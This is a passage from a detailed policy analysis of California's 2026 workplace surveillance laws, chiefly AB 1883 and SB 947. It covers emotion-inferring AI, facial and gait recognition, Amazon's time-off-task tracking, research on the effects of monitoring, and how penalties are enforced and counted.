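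These were good objections to the March text, which covered any tool that "identifies" workers engaged in protected activity. A camera above a warehouse gate does that whenever it records a picket line. The April 13 amendment removed the word, although both coalitions kept objecting to it in their letters. Committee staff answered that employers could keep their surveillance technologies and "simply cannot use them for narrow, overly invasive purposes." Under the amended bill, a city could have kept its badge readers but could not have searched the logs to find out who had attended a union meeting.

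The amendment left some problems unsolved. A county that searched its chat records to investigate a fraud complaint might have inferred which employee made it, and reporting fraud is often protected activity. The April text had no exception for investigations, though the local governments specifically wanted to protect theirs.

The business coalition also worried about surveys in which employees volunteer their religion or veteran status, and about mentoring programs for neurodivergent staff. This concern was weaker, because recording what someone chose to disclose is not the same as inferring it. However, a tool that guessed employees' disabilities from their attendance at a mentoring program would have broken the rule.

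### What still protects organizing

The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, gives most private-sector employees the right to organize and forbids employers to interfere. Under the Act, the NLRB already treats an ordinary camera differently from one aimed at a strike. It generally lets employers observe open activity on their premises in the usual way, but in *F.W. Woolworth* (1993) it held that photographing or filming peaceful picketing without a proper justification is unlawful because it tends to intimidate people. The warehouse in the coalition's example could normally leave its gate camera running, but pointing an extra camera at the pickets would be risky.

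The federal act is less useful against predictions. A company that combines unemployment figures with its own sales data is not watching anyone organize, and workers may never find out. Firing or threatening workers because of the prediction would be illegal. Easing quotas before a union vote to win support can also be illegal, since the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Exchange Parts* (1964) that employers may not grant benefits to influence a union election.

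In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to discourage organizing. The board never adopted the proposal, and Abruzzo's successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

The federal act does not cover independent contractors, farm workers or public employees. California has separate labor relations laws for farm workers and public employees, but independent contractors have no comparable general protection. The NLRB can order employers to rehire people, pay lost wages and post notices, but it cannot fine them.

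The California Consumer Privacy Act treats information that reveals union membership as sensitive. It also covers inferences about a person, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose them on request. An employee of a large company could therefore ask to see their own union-risk score. A score for a whole store is harder to obtain, because it isn't about an identifiable person.

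AB 1883 may still ban some union-risk scores. If AI reads employees' survey comments and labels each writer angry or resentful, the employer is inferring emotional states, even if it uses the labels to predict unionizing. A score that uses only pay, staff turnover and location is legal under AB 1883.

If the deleted ban had survived, employers could have challenged it in court. Under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits, and the act arguably prohibits spying on union supporters. The challenge would have been weaker for other kinds of protected activity, such as reporting unpaid wages to the state.

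### Facial recognition for attendance and identity checks

Facial recognition software finds the face in a picture and converts it into a list of numbers. It compares this list with a stored one and reports a match if the two are similar enough. Verification compares a person's face with one stored face, as when a driver takes a selfie to log in. Identification searches a collection of stored faces, as when an employer uses a camera at a factory entrance to identify arriving employees.

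Searching a large collection of faces creates more chances for error than verifying one person's identity. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 10,000 employees' faces for someone who is not among them has about a 10 percent chance of producing a false match. Employers can require a closer match, but the software will then wrongly reject more people.

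In the May analysis on CalMatters, Bryan warns that employers can use products such as Amazon's Rekognition to track attendance, lateness, productivity and location. The March and April versions would have let an employer use a face scanner to open a warehouse door but not also as a time clock, because the exception covered tools used "strictly" for access. The May version would have allowed the time clock but stopped the employer from using the scanner to conclude that someone was late and then disciplining them for it.

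None of these limits is in the signed law. Rekognition can also label faces as happy, sad or angry if the customer requests it. Amazon warns in its documentation that the labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. An employer that requested these labels for its staff would still struggle to argue that it was not trying to recognize emotions.

**The Uber Eats dispute**

The unions' letter mentions a lawsuit by an Uber Eats driver who lost access to the app because facial recognition failed to identify him. The letter does not name him, but the description fits Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England. Uber removed him from the app in 2021, citing "continued mismatches" between his selfies and his profile photo. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union supported his race discrimination claim. The commission said he had no clear and effective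 way to challenge the technology.

Uber settled the case in 2024, before a final hearing, so the tribunal never decided whether the software was biased. The company said its checks included "robust human review" and that automated facial verification was not the reason he had temporarily lost access to the app. He later returned to work on it.

There is strong evidence that facial recognition's error rates differ by race, but it applies only partly to Manjang's case. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or two Asian people as to confuse two white people. Manjang's complaint was that the software failed to recognize him, and racial differences in that kind of error were much smaller. The best systems have improved since then,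 but a platform that runs a million checks a day would still reject 1,000 genuine drivers if its software failed once in 1,000 checks.

The May version of AB 1883 would probably have covered a similar case in California, because it protected contractors and mentioned deactivation. The signed law would not help the driver. It does not limit identity checks, and most app-based drivers in California are independent contractors under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure. Proposition 22 does require platforms to offer an appeals process to drivers whose contracts they end. Federal law also bans race discrimination in contracts, but the driver would have to prove intent, which is hard when the cause is a software error.

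Employees have more protection. An employee who lost a job because of a biased face scanner could sue under the Fair Employment and Housing Act. SB 947's limit on automated dismissals might also help, but the Government Code's general definition of an automated decision system excludes "identity and access management tools." If courts applied the same exclusion to SB 947, employers could argue that the limit does not cover face checks.

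Section 1051 of the Labor Code sets a narrower limit that bars employers from requiring employees to be photographed or fingerprinted in order to pass the images to a third party who could use them to the employees' detriment. Cities can also give employees more protection, because AB 1883 does not override local ordinances that provide equal or greater protection.

### Gait analysis

Gait recognition software usually extracts a person's outline from each frame of a video, or estimates the positions of the joints. It then measures how the outline or joint positions change over several steps and compares the pattern with stored ones. The vendor RecFaces says that its technology works when a face is hidden and that "every person's gait has no duplicates." Committee staff quoted this in April to show that such products exist, but left open whether they work as advertised.

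Hanqing Chao and colleagues reported in *GaitSet* (2019) that their gait-recognition system identified about 95 percent of people walking normally in a laboratory dataset, but only about 70 percent when they wore coats. When Jinkai Zheng and colleagues tested it on video from a supermarket in *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and a Benchmark* (2022), it was right about 37 percent of the time. Newer systems do considerably better on the same footage, but an employer would still have little reason to identify staff by their walk when a badge is cheaper and more reliable.

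Gait is more useful to an employer for learning about someone's health or work. The unions quoted the company KZero, which markets gait recognition as a way of "identifying health risks in individuals" and suggests that insurers might use the results to set premiums. The business coalition wanted to keep a more ordinary use, in which logistics tools assess employees' walking to help organize a warehouse or assign duties. The April wording would have banned these tools if they drew conclusions about individuals. A system that only measured average walking times between shelves would probably have been legal.

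Gait analysis at work is now legal under AB 1883 unless AI uses it to infer emotions. The privacy act counts gait patterns as biometric information, so employees of the companies it covers can ask to see what their employer has collected. The Fair Employment and Housing Act protects employees more strongly where health is involved. It generally forbids employers with at least five employees to make medical inquiries unless they are related to the job and necessary for the business.

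Suppose a warehouse's cameras detect that a packer has started to limp. If the company uses the footage to shorten everyone's walking routes, it probably breaks no law. Searching the footage for signs of arthritis may be an illegal medical inquiry. If the company dismisses the packer because of the limp, the packer may have a claim for disability discrimination.

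## Productivity tracking, which the law leaves alone

Much of the surveillance that workers complain about measures how fast they work and how long they pause. AB 1883 does not restrict this tracking, even though the law's definition of a surveillance tool includes "continuous incremental time-tracking tools." Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example. In their April analysis of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the warehouses perhaps the most extreme case of intrusive employer surveillance.

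### How a pause becomes a warning

Warehouse workers at Amazon scan items as they pick, stow or pack them. Each scan records the time and the worker's login, so the records used to track packages also track workers. A worker's rate is the number of items handled per hour. "Time off task" is the total of the gaps between scans that do not match a scheduled break or other known activity. The Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee also described "takt time", the time allowed for each task.

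Suppose a worker with a target of 175 scans an hour makes 164, about 94 percent of the target. Later the scanner records nothing from 10:12 to 10:27 or from 2:05 to 2:22, so the worker has 32 minutes off task. The scanner data do not show whether the worker was in the bathroom, chatting, or looking for someone to fix a conveyor. (The gaps are made up, but the scan counts come from a 2017 warning to a worker in New Jersey.)

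Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers* (2022) drew on documents from a labor board dispute at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse. Under the rules in those documents, a worker could get a written warning for spending 30 minutes off task in one day. Committee staff add that Amazon could fire a worker for 120 minutes off task in one day, or for 30 minutes on each of three days within a year. Workers said that time off task included bathroom trips, conversations and going to the wrong workstation.

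Amazon's guidance for managers (2023), posted online by the British legal group Foxglove, likewise sets a first written warning at 30 to 59 minutes. It tells managers to check the totals during the shift and talk to workers whose totals are high. A manager can subtract time for a "true barrier," such as a tracking error, and may then move on to the "next highest offender." The manager must consult human resources before giving any formal feedback. If the total could lead to a final warning or dismissal, the manager moves the conversation to an office and the worker writes a statement.

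Reuters found in 2022 that Amazon issued more than 13,000 disciplinary notices at the Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, according to the version of its story in Star Vision News. About 5,300 people worked there at the time. That is roughly 2.5 notices per job, but fewer per person if many workers left and were replaced. According to the version in Claims Journal, one reprimand was for six minutes off task and another was for exceeding a break by four minutes, but the notices in the records may not be representative.

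### What Amazon says, and what has changed

Amazon says it uses time off task mainly to find problems with equipment and software, and only secondarily to identify people who underperform. In June 2021 it announced in *Update on our vision to be Earth’s Best Employer* that it would average the figure over a longer period. Business Insider noted that the company did not say how long.

Averaging helps a worker who has one bad day. Someone with 32 minutes off task on Monday and 2 minutes on each of the next four days has a daily average of 8 minutes. Averaging helps much less if a worker has a medical condition that requires long bathroom breaks every day. Committee staff describe the daily thresholds in the present tense, but their source documents may reflect the policy before this change.

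Amazon also says it has no fixed quotas, a claim the Senate HELP Committee's report calls false. The dispute matters in California because AB 701, a 2021 law on large warehouses, requires employers to give workers a written description of any quota. The law also forbids quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. In 2024 the Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over missing quota notices at two warehouses in Southern California. Amazon appealed, saying it judges workers against their colleagues' performance over time and does not use quotas as the law defines them.

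More recently, Amazon has automated decisions about where its warehouse employees work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) summarizes a Business Insider report on software that recommends moving workers as package volumes change. Managers said the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon planned to enforce more of the software's recommendations.

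### Why this stays legal under AB 1883

Amazon is an employer, and the scanners it uses on employees collect information about them. But a scanner system that only adds up the time between scans probably does not use AI, because this is simple arithmetic.

The April analysis describes AI cameras at Amazon workstations that register where products are and record workers' mistakes. Amazon would not break the law by using AI this way, because a mistake is not an emotional state and a video of someone's hands is not neural data. The safety clause is irrelevant because the prohibitions don't cover this use.

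The same reasoning applies to office software. The Assembly Privacy committee's 2026 analysis of SB 947 describes WorkTime, which monitors computer activity and ranks office workers by productivity and distraction. The table shows how AB 1883 applies to common tools and what would change that.

| Tool | Legal under AB 1883? | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that measures rate and time off task | Yes | AI that predicts frustration from slower scans |
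| Keystroke and mouse logging | Yes | AI that infers stress or anger from typing rhythm |
| Screen capture | Yes | AI that judges mood from messages on the screen |
| Location tracking | Yes | AI that infers mood from a worker's movements |
| Webcam software that checks attention | Probably | AI that labels the worker bored or annoyed |
| Alerts about "toxic" tone in messages | Arguable | AI that treats tone as a sign of anger |

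MIT Technology Review, quoted in the April analysis, attributes the feature in the last row to Teramind, a monitoring company with more than 10,000 clients. A filter for slurs only detects words, but a model that scores how hostile a message sounds raises the same question as software that scores empathy or aggression.

Other laws limit some of these tools. For example, Section 637.7 of the Penal Code generally forbids attaching a tracking device to a vehicle without its owner's consent, so an employer can track its own vans but cannot secretly put a tracker on an employee's car.

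### Does monitoring raise output?

On average, research finds that monitoring workers has little effect on output and causes a small increase in stress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023), by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring raised stress regardless of how employers did it, but workers had better attitudes when it was transparent and less invasive.

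Another meta-analysis, by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022), put numbers on similar results. It reports correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | -0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | -0.10 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

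The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. For stress this is 0.11², or about 1 percent, so most differences in stress between workers are unrelated to whether their employer monitors them. But these averages combine very different practices. Recording a few calls at a call center could affect workers quite differently from disciplining warehouse workers for half an hour of pauses.

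Employers can point to stronger results from particular workplaces:

- In *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer randomly gave some minibus owners in Kenya access to data from trackers in their vehicles. Drivers for those owners worked harder and took fewer risks with the vehicles, and the owners' profits rose.
- Thomas Hubbard estimated in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) that advanced on-board computers raised the use of trucks' capacity by 13 percent among trucks that had them.
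- Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to detect theft at different times. Theft fell, and an early version of their paper, *Cleaning House*, put the rise in revenue at about 7 percent.

These gains are large enough to matter, and the Kenyan experiment is good evidence that monitoring caused them. But in all three cases the employer had lacked specific information, such as where a truck was or which server was stealing. Amazon already knows how many items each worker handles, so measuring pauses more precisely may add less.

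The gains from monitoring can also fade. Bradley Staats and colleagues studied electronic monitoring of handwashing in 71 hospital units for *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017). Handwashing increased substantially at first and then gradually declined. When hospitals stopped monitoring, it fell below its level before monitoring began. Staff may have come to treat handwashing as something they did because they were monitored.

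Less observation can raise output. *The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) reports an experiment at a Chinese phone factory in which hiding production lines behind curtains increased output by 10 to 15 percent. Workers had better ways of doing the job but concealed them when managers could see. The observers in the experiment were human, so it does not show what would happen if a factory removed its scanners.

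The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, also found mixed effects. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) examined 217 public comments that the White House had collected from workers, employers, researchers and others. The comments show the range of uses but not how common each one is. *Digital Surveillance* (2025) reviewed research on the effects and concluded that monitoring can warn workers of health and safety problems, but can increase anxiety and push people to work at an unsafe pace. It also warned that employers can misjudge performance if their benchmarks are flawed.

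*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, is somewhat more favorable to employers. Managers often said that software for directing, monitoring or evaluating workers improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it, such as unclear responsibility for mistakes or difficulty following the software's logic. The survey measured managers' opinions and did not test whether their decisions had improved.

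### Injuries and turnover

The evidence on injuries is more worrying than the evidence on output, but also more disputed. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that Washington State regulators found a "direct connection" between monitoring and discipline at Amazon's DuPont warehouse and musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints and similar tissue, often from repetitive work. The state fined Amazon $7,000. Amazon contested this citation and later ones, and in 2024 a judge at the state's appeals board ruled in its favor, finding that regulators had not proved their case.

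The Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, reported in December 2024 that injuries at Amazon's warehouses in 2023 were more than 30 percent above the industry average, and that Amazon's own researchers had found a link between speed and injuries. Amazon called the report misleading and said a later internal review had found the researchers' analysis flawed. Comparisons with the industry average can mislead because warehouses differ in their size, the work they do and how carefully they record injuries.

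In *Pain Points* (2023), Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers. About 41 percent said they had been injured on the job, and 69 percent had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion from work. The survey has no comparison group of similar warehouses without scanners, so it cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of heavy, repetitive work. Scanners let the employer enforce a fast work rate, which plausibly contributes to injuries and exhaustion because workers lift and twist more in the same shift.

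The evidence on whether monitoring makes people quit is weaker. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year even before the pandemic, but low pay, night shifts and physical strain can all cause people to leave. In the restaurant study, most of the gain came from existing staff changing their behavior rather than from replacing them.

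Overall, the evidence for limiting how employers use productivity data is stronger than the evidence for banning its collection. The broader California bills mostly set limits on how employers could use the data.

### The bills that would have reached tracking

AB 1651, a 2022 bill by Assembly member Ash Kalra, was the most ambitious. It would have let employers monitor workers electronically only for certain purposes and by the least invasive means. It would also have required them to give notice, let workers see and correct their data, and assess the effects of automated systems. The bill died without a vote on the Assembly floor.

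**AB 1221**

Bryan's 2025 bill took up many of the same ideas. GovBuddy's *AB 1221* (2026) gives the bill's text, which required employers to give written notice 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool. The notice had to state what data the tool would collect, why the employer needed it, how often the tool would monitor people, who could see the data and whether the employer would use it in decisions about workers. Vendors could not sell the data, and employers could not give it to police without a court order.

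The limits on discipline would have affected Amazon most. An employer could not have relied primarily on surveillance data to discipline or fire anyone. If the data contributed to a decision, a human reviewer would have had to investigate separately, and the worker could have asked to correct mistakes. Amazon could have kept its scanners, but it could not have issued a warning for 30 minutes off task unless other evidence carried more weight than the scanner data.

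AB 1221 would also have let employers keep only data that was reasonably necessary, yet required them to retain the data behind employment decisions for at least five years. The five-year rule would have helped workers challenge a dismissal, but it would also have created long records of their behavior. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, and it formally died on January 31, 2026.

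**SB 238**

Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas proposed a bill to make workplace surveillance public without restricting it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 238* (2025), employers would have had to report all their surveillance tools to the state each year, and the state would have published the reports. The Senate passed this version of the bill 27–10 in June 2025.

A June 2026 amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 238* (2026), narrowed the bill to for-profit businesses with more than 100 employees. It replaced publication of each notice with a summary report to the Legislature by 2029, but businesses would still have had to send their notices to employees and unions. On July 1, Smallwood-Cuevas canceled a hearing in the Assembly Privacy committee, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2026). The two-year session ended on August 31 with no recorded vote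 in that committee, so the bill almost certainly died.

**AB 1331**

Assembly member Sade Elhawary's bill became law after losing most of its scope. Early versions, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), barred surveillance in private, off-duty areas and required employers to disable their tools outside working hours. Later versions covered "employee-only, employer-designated areas," and the final law covers only bathrooms.

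**SB 7**

Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill would have limited how employers use automated scores. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the bill would have barred employers from disciplining or firing people based solely on automated systems, and from using such systems to infer a worker's religion or punish union activity.

Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He objected to the notice requirements and to a limit that would have prevented employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an automated system. He wrote that the ratings limit would take away "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees." He also wanted to see how the privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked before adding a law. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and called for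 a "thoughtful, targeted approach."

### What SB 947 adds

McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, is more relevant to productivity tracking than AB 1883. It is Chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes, and its rules take effect on July 1, 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) explains that, in response to the veto, the new bill dropped the requirement for notice before use and the limit on customer ratings.

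The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system for discipline or dismissal. If an employer relies primarily on one, the law requires it to:

1. have a person corroborate the decision, and drop the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading
2. tell the employee in writing, when announcing the decision, that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result
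3. describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks

Suppose a warehouse fires a worker in August 2027 because software has flagged too much time off task. The warehouse might argue that the law excludes calculators and databases, and that a total of minutes is just a calculation. The worker could answer that the law expressly covers "data analytics" that produces a score. This argument is stronger if the software ranks people or recommends discipline. SB 947 also has its own exclusion for identity and access tools, which could exempt face checks.

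Even if the law applies, the review may not be demanding. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. Under the final text, the reviewer can corroborate the decision with the same data that went into the score. A manager could therefore check the scan log, see the same 32-minute gap and approve the warning without finding out why the worker stopped. The duty to reject misleading output should still help a worker who can show that a conveyor had broken down. Once the worker proves that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

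Amazon's written process already includes a manager and human resources, so SB 947 might not change it much. The law will matter more where software issues warnings that nobody reviews. Unions cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. A poll by a résumé website is weak evidence of how common this is.

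SB 947 also restores part of what the Senate cut from AB 1883. Employers may not use an automated decision system to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The phrase in the June version was "predict or take," so the final wording arguably allows an employer to predict which workers might unionize, as long as it never acts on the prediction.

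### The other worker laws of 2026

AB 1331, now Chapter 851, prohibits employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms unless a court orders it. The ban applies whether or not the tool uses AI, although the California Federation of Labor Unions describes it as a ban on AI surveillance. Employees may generally leave their devices outside, but employers can require a badge or alarm that records no audio or video and has no built-in AI.

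AB 1883 protects privacy inside the bathroom but expressly lets employers use surveillance tools to check when someone enters and leaves. A warehouse worker can leave the scanner at the door, but the gap between scans still appears in the time-off-task total. AB 701 is more useful to that worker because it forbids warehouse quotas that prevent bathroom use.

SB 951, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes's law on layoff notices, covers relocations and closures too. According to Xinhua, it applies when automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses. It also directs the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring and the workforce.

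The labor federation's list includes several laws for particular occupations:

- AB 1979 requires licensed health care professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice.
- SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI.
- AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

None of these restricts productivity tracking. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

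### State rules on automated decisions

Two sets of regulations apply alongside these laws. One, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, covers businesses subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act. By January 1, 2027, a business that uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in important employment decisions must give notice beforehand, explain the technology on request and, in some cases, let people opt out. A business can avoid these duties if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision.

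The agency's rules on risk assessments come closer to regulating monitoring itself. They require a business to weigh the benefits against the risks to privacy when it systematically observes employees and uses automated processing to infer things such as their performance at work. A large warehouse company might have to document why it needs its productivity scores, but it would not have to publish the assessment or get workers' consent. SB 947 expressly leaves the agency's automated-decision rules in force for the businesses they cover.

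The Civil Rights Council's rules set out how California's anti-discrimination law applies to automated systems. They took effect on October 1, 2025, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation*. The rules require employers to keep relevant records for four years and state that tests of reaction time or dexterity can disadvantage people with disabilities. A warehouse worker whose disability makes scanning slower could use the anti-discrimination law to ask for a different target, but a healthy worker who finds the pace exhausting could not.

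### Too little or too much?

Annette Bernhardt directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, whose research legislative staff used for several of these bills. She told the journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that the signing was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but that "there's much more to be done" to build strong technology rights for workers. Productivity tracking supports her point, because an employer in California still needs no special reason to time every pause a worker takes, and the state's new laws mainly affect what happens after the employer has the data.

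The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Its coalition said that SB 947 would regulate even low-risk software and that small businesses could face expensive lawsuits over a misstep. The concern about cost is reasonable because the law has no exemption for small employers, but employers must corroborate and notify only when they rely primarily on automated output to discipline or fire someone.

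The complaint is weaker against AB 1883. The California Farm Bureau wrote in September that the bill would severely restrain "productivity monitoring technology or worksite access monitoring." The signed text restricts neither unless the employer also uses AI to read emotions or collect neural data. In *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, Barnes & Thornburg correctly tells employers that the law "does not ban workplace surveillance across the board."

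## Who can enforce the law, and what a violation costs

Section 1582 of the Labor Code lets the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce AB 1883. Suppose a private call center in Stockton has 300 agents and uses AI software that labels their voices as warm, bored or irritated. Its managers keep the software running after January 1, 2027, for reasons other than safety, and no federal requirement applies.

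### How an agent would find out

Unlike Bryan's failed AB 1221, AB 1883 does not require employers to tell workers what their software does. Many workers know that their employer monitors them but not how much, or what happens to the information, Assembly Appropriations staff wrote in an April analysis on CalMatters.

Whether the Stockton agents notice depends on the product. If it shows pop-ups during calls, they will know at once that something is judging their tone. If it scores recordings overnight and sends the results only to supervisors, they may never find out. An agent who suspects something has a few ways to check:

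- If the California Consumer Privacy Act covers the company, the agent can ask for their scores. The company has 45 days to answer and can extend that once by another 45.
- Section 1198.5 of the Labor Code lets employees inspect and copy personnel records about their performance, usually within 30 days. The scores will appear only if the company keeps them in those records.
- If the agents have a union, it can ask for information it needs to represent them.

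These rights are of little use to a worker who doesn't suspect a violation, so most cases will probably start with a visible alert, a disciplinary meeting where a manager mentions a score, or a tip from a supervisor.

AB 1883 does not itself prohibit retaliation, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency or a superior. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the penalty can reach $10,000, which is 20 times the penalty for a single violation of AB 1883.

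### From complaint to citation

An agent can report the company to the Labor Commissioner but cannot make the Commissioner act. The bill required the Commissioner to enforce it until August 21, when an amendment changed "shall" to "may," and the signed text kept "may." The same amendment, shown in the bill's versions on CalMatters, removed a reference to section 98, which sets up the hearings where workers bring individual wage claims, so the agent has no clear right to a hearing.

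The signed law still refers to four other sections of the Labor Code. Section 98.3 covers lawsuits by the Commissioner, sections 98.7 and 98.74 cover retaliation cases, and section 1197.1 covers citations for underpaying workers. None of them was written with surveillance software in mind, so the Commissioner will have to adapt them. A case against the Stockton company might go as follows:

1. **Complaint.** An agent reports the software. Section 98.7 gives workers one year to complain of retaliation, so an agent would be wise to report within a year here too.
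2. **Investigation.** The Commissioner's staff ask for the vendor's contract, the software's settings and a sample of scores. They can subpoena records if the company refuses.
3. **Temporary relief.** The Commissioner seeks to have the software switched off while the investigation continues. Section 1582 mentions "ordering" such relief, but through the procedures in the other sections. Under section 98.7, that means asking a court for an injunction.
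4. **Citation.** If the investigation confirms the violation, the Commissioner issues a citation with a penalty.
5. **Appeal.** Under section 1197.1, the company has 15 business days to request an informal hearing, which the Commissioner's office should hold within 30 days. The hearing officer can uphold, change or dismiss the citation. The company then has 45 days to ask a superior court to review the decision.

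The Commissioner can also sue instead of issuing a citation. A public prosecutor can sue too, without the Commissioner's permission. Here, that prosecutor could be the Attorney General, the San Joaquin County district attorney or Stockton's city attorney. An arbitration agreement between the company and its agents does not block a suit by the Commissioner or a prosecutor.

### What a court can order

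In a civil action, the Commissioner or prosecutor can ask for:

- a temporary or preliminary injunction, such as an order to stop scoring agents
- a penalty of up to $500 for each violation
- punitive damages
- reasonable attorney's fees and costs

Section 1582(c) is badly drafted where it allows "injunctive relief, including punitive damages," because an injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, not an award of money. A court would probably treat punitive damages as a separate remedy. California normally reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, and usually requires some actual damage first. An employer that kept the software because a lawyer misread the safety clause should not owe punitive damages, but one that hid it from investigators might. Government Code section 818 protects public employers from these damages, which answers part of the County of Fresno's objection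 to the bill.

The list doesn't include compensation. Earlier versions let workers sue for "damages caused by the violation," but the Senate deleted both that sentence and the workers' right to sue. If the Stockton company fires an agent for sounding irritated, AB 1883 does not clearly entitle the agent to lost wages. The agent might recover them under another law, for example by showing that the software penalized a disability.

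### How many violations are there?

The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation, which is still undecided. The table shows the Stockton company's maximum penalty for a year, assuming each agent takes 50 calls a day and works 240 days.

| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Using the software at all | 1 | $500 |
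| Each agent scored | 300 | $150,000 |
| Each agent in each two-week pay period | 7,800 | $3.9 million |
| Each call scored | 3.6 million | $1.8 billion |

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned employers that the sum could grow quickly if violations "are counted per employee, per use, or per incident," but did not predict how courts would count them.

The March version of the bill set the penalty at up to $500 "per employee for each violation." Under that wording, the Stockton company would have faced at least $150,000. The April 13 amendment removed "per employee." The company could argue that the Legislature rejected multiplying the penalty by the number of agents, leaving a single violation for a single piece of software. But the change may have been meant only to stop an enforcer from multiplying by employees and then again by the number of times the company used the tool on each of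 them. The amendment removed an express instruction to multiply but did not define a violation. Committee staff did not explain the amendment.

AB 1883 does not cap penalties or specify the unit for counting them. Other parts of the Labor Code usually specify the unit. Section 1197.1 sets underpayment penalties per employee and per pay period. The state's paid sick leave law, whose enforcement language AB 1883 follows closely, counts some penalties by the day and caps them at $4,000.

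The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *People v. Superior Court* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales. The consumer law at issue set a penalty "for each violation," and the court counted the people the sellers had deceived rather than the number of false statements. Applied to Stockton, that approach gives one violation per agent. It also fits section 1581, which forbids using the software "on employees."

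A count by pay period is harder to justify, since emotion scoring has nothing to do with payday and the Legislature did not include that unit in AB 1883. But a company that continues after a warning would struggle to argue that a whole year of scoring is one violation per agent. In *Amaral v. Cintas* (2008), a wage case, a California appeals court held that an employer owed only the lower "initial" penalty rate until the Commissioner or a court had told it that it was breaking the law. AB 1883 has no second rate, but a judge could also distinguish between violations before and after a warning when choosing an amount below $500.

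Judges can also reduce a large total. In *Carrington v. Starbucks* (2018), an appeals court upheld a penalty of only $5 per violation for missed meal breaks, or $150,000 in total, partly because the company had tried to comply. The court relied on a different law, but the words "up to" in AB 1883 similarly allow judges to set a lower penalty. Counting each call as a separate violation would produce a penalty so far out of proportion to the harm that a court would probably reject the count or cut the total under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

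The best estimate for the Stockton company is therefore $150,000 or less for a first case. A business with 300 employees may spend more than that defending the case.

### Why workers lost the right to sue

Until August 13, the bill would have let a worker who "suffered a violation," or that worker's union, sue for damages. Bryan removed this private right of action in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's addendum lists the change under "Author Amendments" and gives no reason. The *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, also lists the deletion.

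Like the summary on GovBuddy, a post on the blog OnLabor published after the bill passed missed the change. Its author, Harvard law student Anthony Chen, wrote that the bill included "a private right of action for affected workers."

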